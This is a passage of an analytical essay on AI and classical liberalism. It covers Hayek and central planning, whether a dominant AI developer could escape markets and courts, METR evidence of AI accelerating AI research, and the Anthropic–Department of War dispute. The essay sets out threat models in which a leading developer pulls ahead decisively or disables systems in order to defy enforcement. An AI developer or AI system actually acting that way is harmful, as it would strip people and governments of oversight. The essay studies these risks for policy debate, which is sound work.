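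They also argue that a planner who knew everything might still have no advantage. According to a standard theorem in economics, competitive markets without market failures reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A perfect planner could at most reach such a point more cheaply, and AI would make trading cheaper too. This is a weaker defence of markets than the argument about eliciting information. It shows only that markets can match a perfect planner, and it excludes monopoly and pollution by assumption. Hayek also warned against relying on proofs of this kind because they treat the relevant knowledge as given.

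In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, and Zoë Hitzig, then at both OpenAI and Harvard, argue that AI can collect much of the knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay local. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a café chain. A manager can make an effort that no contract could specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. She will try harder if she owns the café, because ownership gives her something to fall back on in a dispute with headquarters. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, she should own the café as well, because its ovens are worth little to headquarters without that knowledge.

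AI changes this result by making the knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records, learn a skilled worker's methods from recordings and transcripts, and find patterns in sales data that no person had noticed. Headquarters could then own both the café and the knowledge. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated value that she could produce without headquarters. With two managers, and leaving out a term common to both arrangements, each manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Managers therefore have more incentive under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more incentive when it owns the assets, so under that condition central ownership is certain to produce more.

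Headquarters may also be unable to keep track of every branch. If it can follow only K of N similar branches, the condition for central ownership becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). In a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to meet this condition if headquarters can follow ten cafés. If AI lets it follow all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

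The paper's evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies had a central computer system that told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of the market has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that these trends may not predict the effects of much more powerful AI. The cases show that companies centralised decisions once they could send information cheaply. But Walmart's data recorded what customers chose at market prices when they could also shop elsewhere, so its success is poor evidence that a planner could do without markets.

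In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that people at headquarters have tacit knowledge too, for instance about marketing and supply chains. If AI made that knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does and would have less need to join one. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson doubt that AI will strengthen local decision-makers as much as the centre, partly because single AI agents have often outperformed teams of them. But how well AI agents complete a task has little bearing on whether restaurant owners will be able to buy good AI. The outcome Goldfarb describes depends on wide access to capable models, which competition between developers would make more likely.

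Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation. This is a major concession, because Hayek held that economic problems arise only when something changes. Rapid progress in AI would increase a planner's ability to process information while making the economy harder to predict.

Automation is a more serious problem for Goldstein and Salib's argument, which places tacit information in the heads of workers and consumers. If AI agents did most of the work, the "man on the spot" would often be a program whose records its owner could read and copy. A planner who owned these programs would still have to learn what consumers wanted, but would already have much of the knowledge about production.

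Even if Hayek was right, the inefficiency of central planning protects liberty only indirectly. His argument implies that a centrally planned economy will be poorer than a market economy, not that its rulers will lose power. The Soviet Union allocated labour and capital badly and still lasted for about seventy years. A ruler who values control more than prosperity may accept the loss, and AI could make it smaller.

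### Companies that plan

Large companies plan too. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why they exist if prices coordinate production so well. Inside a company, a manager moves people and equipment by instruction instead of buying their services each day. The essay quotes the economist D. H. Robertson, who called such companies "islands of conscious power". Coase argued that companies exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find suppliers, bargain with them and enforce the contracts. A company can avoid some of these costs, but as it grows, its overheads rise and its overstretched managers make more mistakes. It stops growing when doing one more task itself would cost more than buying it on the market.

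AI lowers both the cost of trading in markets and the cost of managing a firm. Cheaper searching and bargaining would favour small firms that trade with one another, while better central management would favour large ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the second effect to be stronger, but Coase's theory does not settle which will be.

Classical liberals who use Hayek's argument against a planning ministry should therefore be willing to apply it to a giant company. Hayek called monopoly a "halfway house" between competition and central planning. A frontier developer whose executives divide its chips between research teams has the same problem as the planner in the hospital example. But it can compare its decisions with the price of renting chips elsewhere, and rivals can take its customers if it chooses badly. These checks would weaken if it bought the chip makers, the hospital and the bank,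 because fewer outside prices would remain. If its internal planning worked well on that scale, a government could take over the company and use the same system.

### Secret decisions about AI

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, applies a similar argument to AI policy. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from that month, he criticised plans for classified government testing of new models. He described society as an information processing system in which everyone works in parallel on what each new level of AI capability means, and public debate and legislation can draw on all that work. Classified testing would leave the decisions to a small group of busy officials, many of whom know little about AI. Ball called such policymaking brittle. He did not blame the officials,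 who were improvising a system from scratch, and said he would object whoever was president.

Public debate has no equivalent of a price. A person who pays too much for chips bears the loss, but a commentator who is wrong about AI may lose nothing, and the loudest contributors may have the most money at stake. Some information should also stay secret, such as an unrepaired flaw in a power company's software. Ball's argument is therefore a stronger case for officials publishing their testing standards and reasons than for publishing every result.

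It also applies to his new employer. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he was joining a frontier developer partly because he could not think clearly about these companies from outside. He expects these companies to make more of the most important decisions about AI before releasing a model, including how to use it internally to build the next one. Those decisions, too, would depend on a small group of people whose mistakes outsiders could not see.

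## When a dominant AI developer becomes as dangerous as a state

Classical liberals who fear the state more than they fear business mostly do so because a customer who dislikes a company's decisions can usually buy from another company, while nobody can switch to a different police force. An AI developer might become so powerful that people could not switch away from it either.

### Market power and coercive power

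A company with market power can withhold something people want. If it also has coercive power, it can punish people for refusing a deal, leaving them worse off than if they had never dealt with it.

Suppose a law firm earns $100 an hour with the leading AI model and $90 with the second best, before paying for either. The leading developer can charge at most $10 an hour more than its rival before the firm switches. If the second-best model fell so far behind that the firm could earn only $20 an hour with it, the leader could charge up to $80 more. It could also demand something other than money, such as asking the firm to drop a client who was suing the developer. The firm could still refuse and earn $20 an hour with the second-best model. But if the developer could respond by emptying the firm's bank account, it would have coercive power.

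Dependence makes the difference between refusing to sell and stealing less clear. If the firm had dismissed most of its staff and could not survive on $20 an hour, a refusal to sell would hurt it almost as much as a theft. But a competitor could remedy the refusal by offering a better model, while it could not recover stolen money.

Pettit's idea of domination covers both cases to some degree. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) argues that the companies behind social media and online advertising already dominate their users, who cannot hold the companies accountable for influencing what users do and think. One example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements don't spoil the surprise. He changed his behaviour because of an algorithm, but he escaped it with a few clicks, so the domination is slight. It would be much worse if he had no other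 browser and no court would hear his complaint.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick explained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how a company could become a state without anyone intending it. People without a government hire agencies to protect them. Customers move to the strongest agency because it wins disputes, and it comes to dominate its territory. It then forbids outsiders from enforcing justice against its customers by methods it considers unreliable, and the outsiders are too weak to stop it. Nozick thought the agency would owe them compensation, which it could provide by protecting them as well. By then it has a monopoly on force and protects everybody in the territory, as a state does.

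AI developers sell answers and labour, not force, but customers could flock to the strongest developer for similar reasons. Companies that feared cyberattacks would want the developer with the best model to defend them, and their fees would help pay for its next model. If this developer began disabling any software it judged dangerous to its customers, including software owned by people who had never hired it, it would be regulating strangers, although it had only set out to sell security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that power in the industry became concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

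Nozick considered a state that arose in this way legitimate as long as it only protected people's rights. A classical liberal who agrees with him cannot object to a dominant developer just because nobody voted for it, and must instead ask what limits its power. Stanger (2026) objects in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that, because people increasingly read, deliberate and decide through AI, a few private firms are in effect writing constitutional rules without involving citizens. Comparing these rules to a constitution is fair if people have to live under one company's rules, but much less so if they can easily choose another's.

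Bostrom's singleton is the extreme case, because people would have nowhere to escape to. But a developer could become as dangerous as a state long before becoming a singleton, since no existing state is one.

These ideas suggest four questions to ask of any developer:

- **Can people leave?** This includes people who never chose to deal with the company.
- **Can rivals catch up?** If they can, the company has to keep treating its customers well.
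- **Can courts bind it?** The test is whether it has to obey an order that it badly wants to ignore.
- **Can it use or direct force?** It might do so by sabotaging computers, or through soldiers and police who depend on its systems.

A reader of the essay *The Technology of Liberalism* thought that a decent society depends on spreading out the power to attack, not economic power, because a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive and still not be free. This goes too far, since money can buy weapons and influence governments, but it helps explain why a hugely profitable company still obeys a judge whose orders the police can enforce.

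In late 2026 the answers are mostly reassuring. Customers can choose between several capable models, and no developer has an army.

### How the answers could change

The fear that one developer could escape all these limits rests on four premises:

1. AI speeds up research on AI.
2. The leading developer's gains compound, so its lead grows.
3. The lead becomes decisive, meaning large enough to overcome all opposition.
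4. Customers' freedom to leave then no longer protects them.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

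The size of the effect is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

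People could also have caused some of the speed-up by inventing better methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models are unlikely to explain all of the speed-up, because METR's baseline period already includes about a year of them.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated the effect from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

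AI is much less useful for research that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially, but mostly where people or computers can check the results.

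### Whether the leader pulls away

Faster research widens a developer's lead only if the developer speeds up more than its rivals. If two developers are six months apart and both double their speed, they will reach each new level of capability closer together in time. But if the leader makes two years' worth of progress in the next year while its rival makes one year's worth, its lead will grow from six months to 18, measured at the old pace. METR examined only Anthropic, so its assessment does not show that Anthropic is speeding up more than its competitors, who also use AI in their research.

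In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers whether the gains will compound. He divides the process into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After reading METR's assessment, he thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because researchers need chips to run experiments, and extra labour may achieve little once chips run short. A doubling of speed rules out the view that this shortage already prevents acceleration, but the shortage could still do so later. Davidson thinks whether the gains will compound "could go either way".

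If chips did become the limit, the developer with the most chips would benefit more than the one with the best model, and money would matter even more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for compute, which leads to better models and more revenue. But the flywheel does not always favour the largest company. The same essay reports that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic, which had started out smaller, was growing about tenfold.

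Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. If so, part of Anthropic's lead comes from knowledge that its rivals could use. Such secrets are hard to keep for long when researchers change jobs, although a developer that needed fewer researchers could keep them more easily.

### What the rankings show

A developer that was pulling away from its rivals should stay at the top of the rankings, but in late 2026 the lead passed from Anthropic to Google and back within a few weeks. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its new index with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put a new Google model first with 59. In November, Artificial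 Analysis ranked Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 first.

Google had been much further behind earlier in the year. In late September, its Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 53 on the previous version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's previous model of that class had scored 30.

The ranking of AI models also depends on the test. On the Arena website, users compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. IT之家's weekly Chinese summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), reported that Gemini 4 Carbon entered Arena's ranking in first place in the week of 9–15 November. A week later, IT之家 reported that Carbon was still first and that Claude Fable 5.2 had entered seventh, 24 points behind Carbon. Under the standard formula for such scores, a 24-point gap means users would prefer Carbon's answer about 53% of the time, which is far from a decisive advantage.

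Competition among the leading AI developers does not mean that newcomers can join them. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on the new Artificial Analysis index when it launched. The best model led the best open-weight model by 12 points, compared with 3 on the old index, though the change of tests may explain some of the difference. There is good evidence that a few very rich companies can overtake one another, but it reveals little about whether a newcomer could.

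Public rankings also omit models that developers have not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that counting Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A developer could keep its best model for its own research and fall in the public rankings while its real lead grew. Its rivals may also have better models than they have released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the gap in the rankings. Outsiders cannot tell which, and a ruler or regulator relying on the rankings might notice a dangerous lead too late.

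### What a tenfold lead would mean

Even a large lead might not be decisive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task AI can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and a model can handle a task of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If a follower repeats the leader's progress L months later, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long:

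| Lead | Calculation | Advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2^(6/3.6) | about 3 times |
| 12 months | 2^(12/3.6) | about 10 times |

With a 12-month lead, one developer's models might manage 30-hour tasks while its rival's managed three-hour ones. This would be a large commercial advantage, but it would not make the leader ten times as powerful. The tasks mostly involve software, and according to *METR Time Horizons*, developers focus unusually hard on coding. The rival could also split some 30-hour jobs into three-hour pieces and have people check each one.

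More importantly, the ratio leaves out most of what makes an organisation powerful, including how many copies of a model a company can run, how much money it has and whom the army obeys. The ratio would also be ten if one company's models could manage ten-minute tasks and the other's one-minute tasks, but neither company could threaten a government. A much smaller ratio could be decisive later if the leader's models could do something that nobody else could defend against, such as disabling an enemy's weapons. The third premise therefore depends on particular abilities and on how quickly others can respond to them. To turn better software into physical power, a developer would also need factories, electricity and land, which governments can still deny it.

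### When leaving no longer helps

Leaving a company protects people only if they have somewhere better to go and the company cannot hurt them after they leave. A reader of Compact joked that consumers will stop buying the computer if being ruled by it is bad. In Nozick's story, the dominant agency decides how outsiders can pursue justice even though they never hired it. Similarly, someone who has never used an AI model may still apply for a loan from a bank that uses one, or live under a government that depends on one. Hamilton makes a related point that social media companies can influence elections, whose results also bind people who do not use their products.

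Customers may also stay when they would all be better off leaving. Suppose 1,000 equally large businesses buy the leading model, and each would like the developer to have less power. A business that leaves on its own loses ground to its competitors and deprives the developer of only 0.1% of its sales. Each therefore has a good reason to stay, even if 500 of them leaving together would force the developer to change its behaviour.

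The threat to leave also depends on the developer needing customers, just as it restrained rulers who needed taxpayers. If its AI could trade, invent products and run factories, a developer might earn more by using its best models itself than by selling access to them. It could then lose customers without much harm, just as a state with enough oil revenue can ignore citizens whose taxes it doesn't need. The threat to leave could therefore stop protecting people even if no developer had a decisive lead over the whole world.

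### Laissez-faire and the remaking of the world

Compact and Dean Ball argued in the summer of 2026 about whether classical liberals can still support leaving the AI industry alone. The dispute began with a passage in Ball's essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation. Ball wrote that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make "new architectures of civilization" possible. The idea intrigued him as a classical liberal but frightened him as a conservative who distrusts top-down projects to remake the world, including libertarian ones.

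Compact replied that this describes what the industry is already trying to do. If the people who expect their AI to rule the world are right, laissez-faire amounts to supporting a top-down project. Industry leaders also predict that their products may create a permanent underclass, which undermines the usual claim that free competition makes everybody richer.

Ball answered this charge by denying that a singleton is likely and by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. He conceded that much of that revolution "was done to people rather than by them", and asked whether a classical liberal of the time should have welcomed it. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that laissez-faire must lead to central control, because it shows that thousands of competing inventors and employers can remake a society with nobody in charge. It is a weaker reply if three or four companies make most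 of the important choices, because the people affected might have no way to refuse, even without a singleton.

Ball takes that danger seriously too. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion each. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in a light-touch policy, but this worry conflicts with that interest. His position is consistent if competition lasts, so evidence about rivals catching up matters more to it than the probability of a singleton.

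### Whether a government could still break up the leader

Goldstein and Salib think that an early lead in a market rarely lasts. Their immediate concern is that whoever reaches space first might claim its resources, but their argument also applies to other markets. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, and has no monopoly on new ways of using it. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

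The point about substitutes is less convincing for AI than for oil. Rockefeller's oil could not help him invent the next fuel, but a developer whose AI did the best research might find the substitutes before anyone else and could keep them to itself. How much this matters depends on whether the leader pulls away from its rivals, and the October and November rankings suggest it has not.

A breakup also works only if the company obeys the order. Standard Oil needed American courts to enforce its contracts, and officials could reach its refineries. Judges and police could do their jobs without the company's help. A developer that supplied AI to hospitals, ministries and the police could threaten to withdraw it, and officials might decide that a breakup was not worth the disruption. In the worst case, the developer could disable the systems needed to enforce the order. Goldstein and Salib's political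 remedy would then fail against the kind of developer it was most needed to restrain.

Delay could have a similar effect. The federal case against Standard Oil lasted about four and a half years, from 1906 to 1911. If the length of tasks AI can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 15 times during a case that long, and the company being sued could have changed greatly by the time it lost.

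For now, a court order would probably be enough to restrain a dominant AI developer, because developers need electricity, banks and staff, and the police can enter a data centre. To keep this advantage, a government would have to make sure before a dispute began that its courts, police and power grid could run without any one developer's models.

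## State control of AI: coercion, ownership and secret access

A government that doesn't depend on a developer's models to run its courts and police can still make that developer obey. Classical liberals want governments to have this ability but worry about how officials will use it. Officials can coerce a developer by threatening its business or ordering it to withdraw a product. They can acquire part of the company and direct it as owners. They can also get its best models before anyone else and keep what they learn secret. In 2026, the US government coerced Anthropic twice, discussed taking shares in AI companies, and gained early access to a model that the public could not use.

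### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill their targets with no human involved.

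In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita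 Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant the company was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the changeover. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. On 3 March, he issued formal designations under two procurement laws.

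### Whether a company may limit an elected government

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to take control of military decisions. The argument behind the complaint runs as follows:

1. Voters choose the government and can remove it. They cannot remove Anthropic's executives.
2. The Constitution and Congress already limit what the military may do.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use adds a limit that voters did not choose and cannot repeal.
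4. A military that depends on the supplier has to respect this limit, perhaps in the middle of a battle.
5. So the military should not accept such terms.

Officials had some evidence for the fourth premise. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a general could reasonably want more than a reassurance afterwards. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, also objected to a supplier of essential AI reserving control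 over lawful military uses, while accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Classical liberals have reason to take this argument seriously, because an executive who could decide during a war which operations may go ahead would hold arbitrary power, however good their reasons. A company that refuses to help with surveillance could later refuse to help defend an ally.

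The second premise is weaker than it looks, because "lawful" includes everything that Congress has not yet thought to forbid. An agency may be able to legally buy data about millions of Americans, who have been protected partly because no agency had enough analysts to read it all. If AI can read it, the law may permit much more surveillance than legislators expected. Anthropic acted like an official who refuses to help a ruler do something legal but dangerous.

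How strong the fourth premise is depends on whether the military has alternatives. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only language model available for classified work, so Anthropic had some leverage. But in September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the changeover was nearly complete. A company that the military can replace in about seven months doesn't have a lasting veto. The government's argument would be much stronger if one developer had a decisive lead.

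Even if all the premises are true, they only justify refusing to buy. Dean Ball made this distinction in March in *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball had worked in the Trump administration when it expanded Anthropic's deal, though not on the deal itself, and he had not yet joined OpenAI when he wrote the essay.

Ball conceded a good deal to the government. Military suppliers often restrict how the military uses their products. A manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, and flying it in others breaches the warranty. But Ball distinguished between saying that a jet is not certified above some altitude and forbidding the air force to fly it there. He thought Anthropic's terms felt more like the prohibition, which is a policy decision, and that the military should probably not accept such terms from private firms. In his view, people who want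 to limit military surveillance should get Congress to pass a law. He added that Congress passes so few laws that people who want something done soon look for another way, and the one Anthropic had was a contract.

Ball thought the department should have cancelled the contract and told its other contractors not to accept similar terms. Instead, Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, which would have included its suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Ball asked readers to imagine the military demanding to buy everyone's search data from Google on the same terms, with Google unable to set conditions or refuse. Ball argued that private property means little if its owner can't refuse a deal with the government.

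The government could answer that property rights have never been absolute in wartime, and that the Defense Production Act already lets it require companies to fill orders. But the designation penalised Anthropic for refusing terms and did not require it to supply anything beyond the changeover. Any other developer negotiating with the department would notice the penalty.

### What the courts decided

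Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law she applied concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits, which existed only in the contract.

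The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that the government could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael had written to Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

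On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. This designation rested on a 2018 law that the majority read more broadly, as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority held that it did not matter that Anthropic had no kill switch, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military cannot use old versions indefinitely. It also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

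Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

For classical liberals, Henderson's warning is the most important point in the case. Every developer shapes its models through training and might one day refuse a term that the department considers essential. On the majority's reading, the Secretary could designate almost any of them, so a developer's safety from designation would depend largely on staying on good terms with him. Pettit's example of the kind master fits this relationship well, even if the Secretary never designates anyone else.

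The power has limits. The surviving designation bars Anthropic only from the Department of War's supply chain, and the company has remained a leading developer. Anthropic had told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April, the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, describing the possible loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Clearinghouse's list of briefs supporting Anthropic includes one that the libertarian Cato Institute joined and others from the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

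On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

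### The June export order

While the courts were considering the designations, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew Fable at about 90 minutes' notice. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company took both models offline to comply. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

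The legal basis was export control, which governments more often apply to weapons parts and, recently, AI chips. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order can apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

Officials gave national security as their reason. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing those concerns. Access began returning the next day. Reports conflict on whether Anthropic knew the reason for the restrictions. Chen reports that the company called the rationale wrong, which suggests that officials had given it one. But Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that Anthropic still did not know the reason when the controls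 ended.

The government may have had a good reason. If officials learn that a model can help foreign hackers shut down hospitals, they should not have to wait for a trial before acting. But the order lasted only 18 days, which also protected it from review. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the designation, even after expediting the case at the company's request. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies. The government can therefore do a company serious harm by withdrawing its product for 18 days without publishing its reasons, and can end the order before any judge has ruled.

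Locke's requirement of published standing laws suggests a modest remedy. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the developer written reasons within a few days. The order would lapse unless a judge, who could read secret evidence in private, extended it. These rules would hardly hinder officials in a real emergency, and would make it harder for them to use emergency powers to settle a quarrel.

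### Secret access

Officials can also gain power by using a model that the public does not have. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a model it had judged too powerful for immediate public release, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun deploying Mythos around this time, weeks after the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

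The classified testing that Ball criticised in June would make such early access routine. Developers would submit new models to government testers before release, and the testers would keep their findings secret. Ball doubted that a few busy officials would know enough to decide well. Classical liberals also have an objection that would apply even if the officials were brilliant.

An agency that tests whether a model can break into computers could also use the model to break into them. At the pace METR measured, three months of exclusive access would give the agency a model that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public's model can. This advantage would not be decisive, but the people the agency watches would not know about it.

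Secret testing could also give officials leverage over developers. If a developer were waiting for permission to release a model while negotiating a military contract, officials could hint that the tests would go better if it accepted their terms. Outsiders could not tell whether a delay was for safety or for bargaining. Limits on official power, like the one Locke placed on a general's power over his soldiers, are hard to enforce when nobody can see how the power is used. Separating the testers from the agencies that buy and use AI would help, much as Eucken wanted his monopoly office kept outside the economics ministry.

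### Public ownership

Nationalization would give the government an owner's rights over a developer as well as a regulator's powers. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the state owns the company outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Both had supporters in Washington by the summer of 2026. According to the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. News outlets reported that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

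Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to go further. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs should not control it when other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at stake. Ackerman attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, and says it would have regulators block a model only if it might cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Ackerman also quotes a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and argues that people outside the companies can't tell whether they are building an extinction machine or inflating a bubble.

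This is a good reason not to take the developers on trust, but it doesn't justify expecting more openness from a state-owned developer. Governments keep their most dangerous weapons programmes secret, so if AI really is a weapon of mass destruction, a nationalized project would probably be classified and the public would see even less of it.

Thierer's main objection, which is close to Hayek's, is that a government that co-owned the developers would have to decide which firms and methods deserved support instead of leaving that to competition. He also argues that state control of communications technology has damaged free speech as well as innovation. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everybody.

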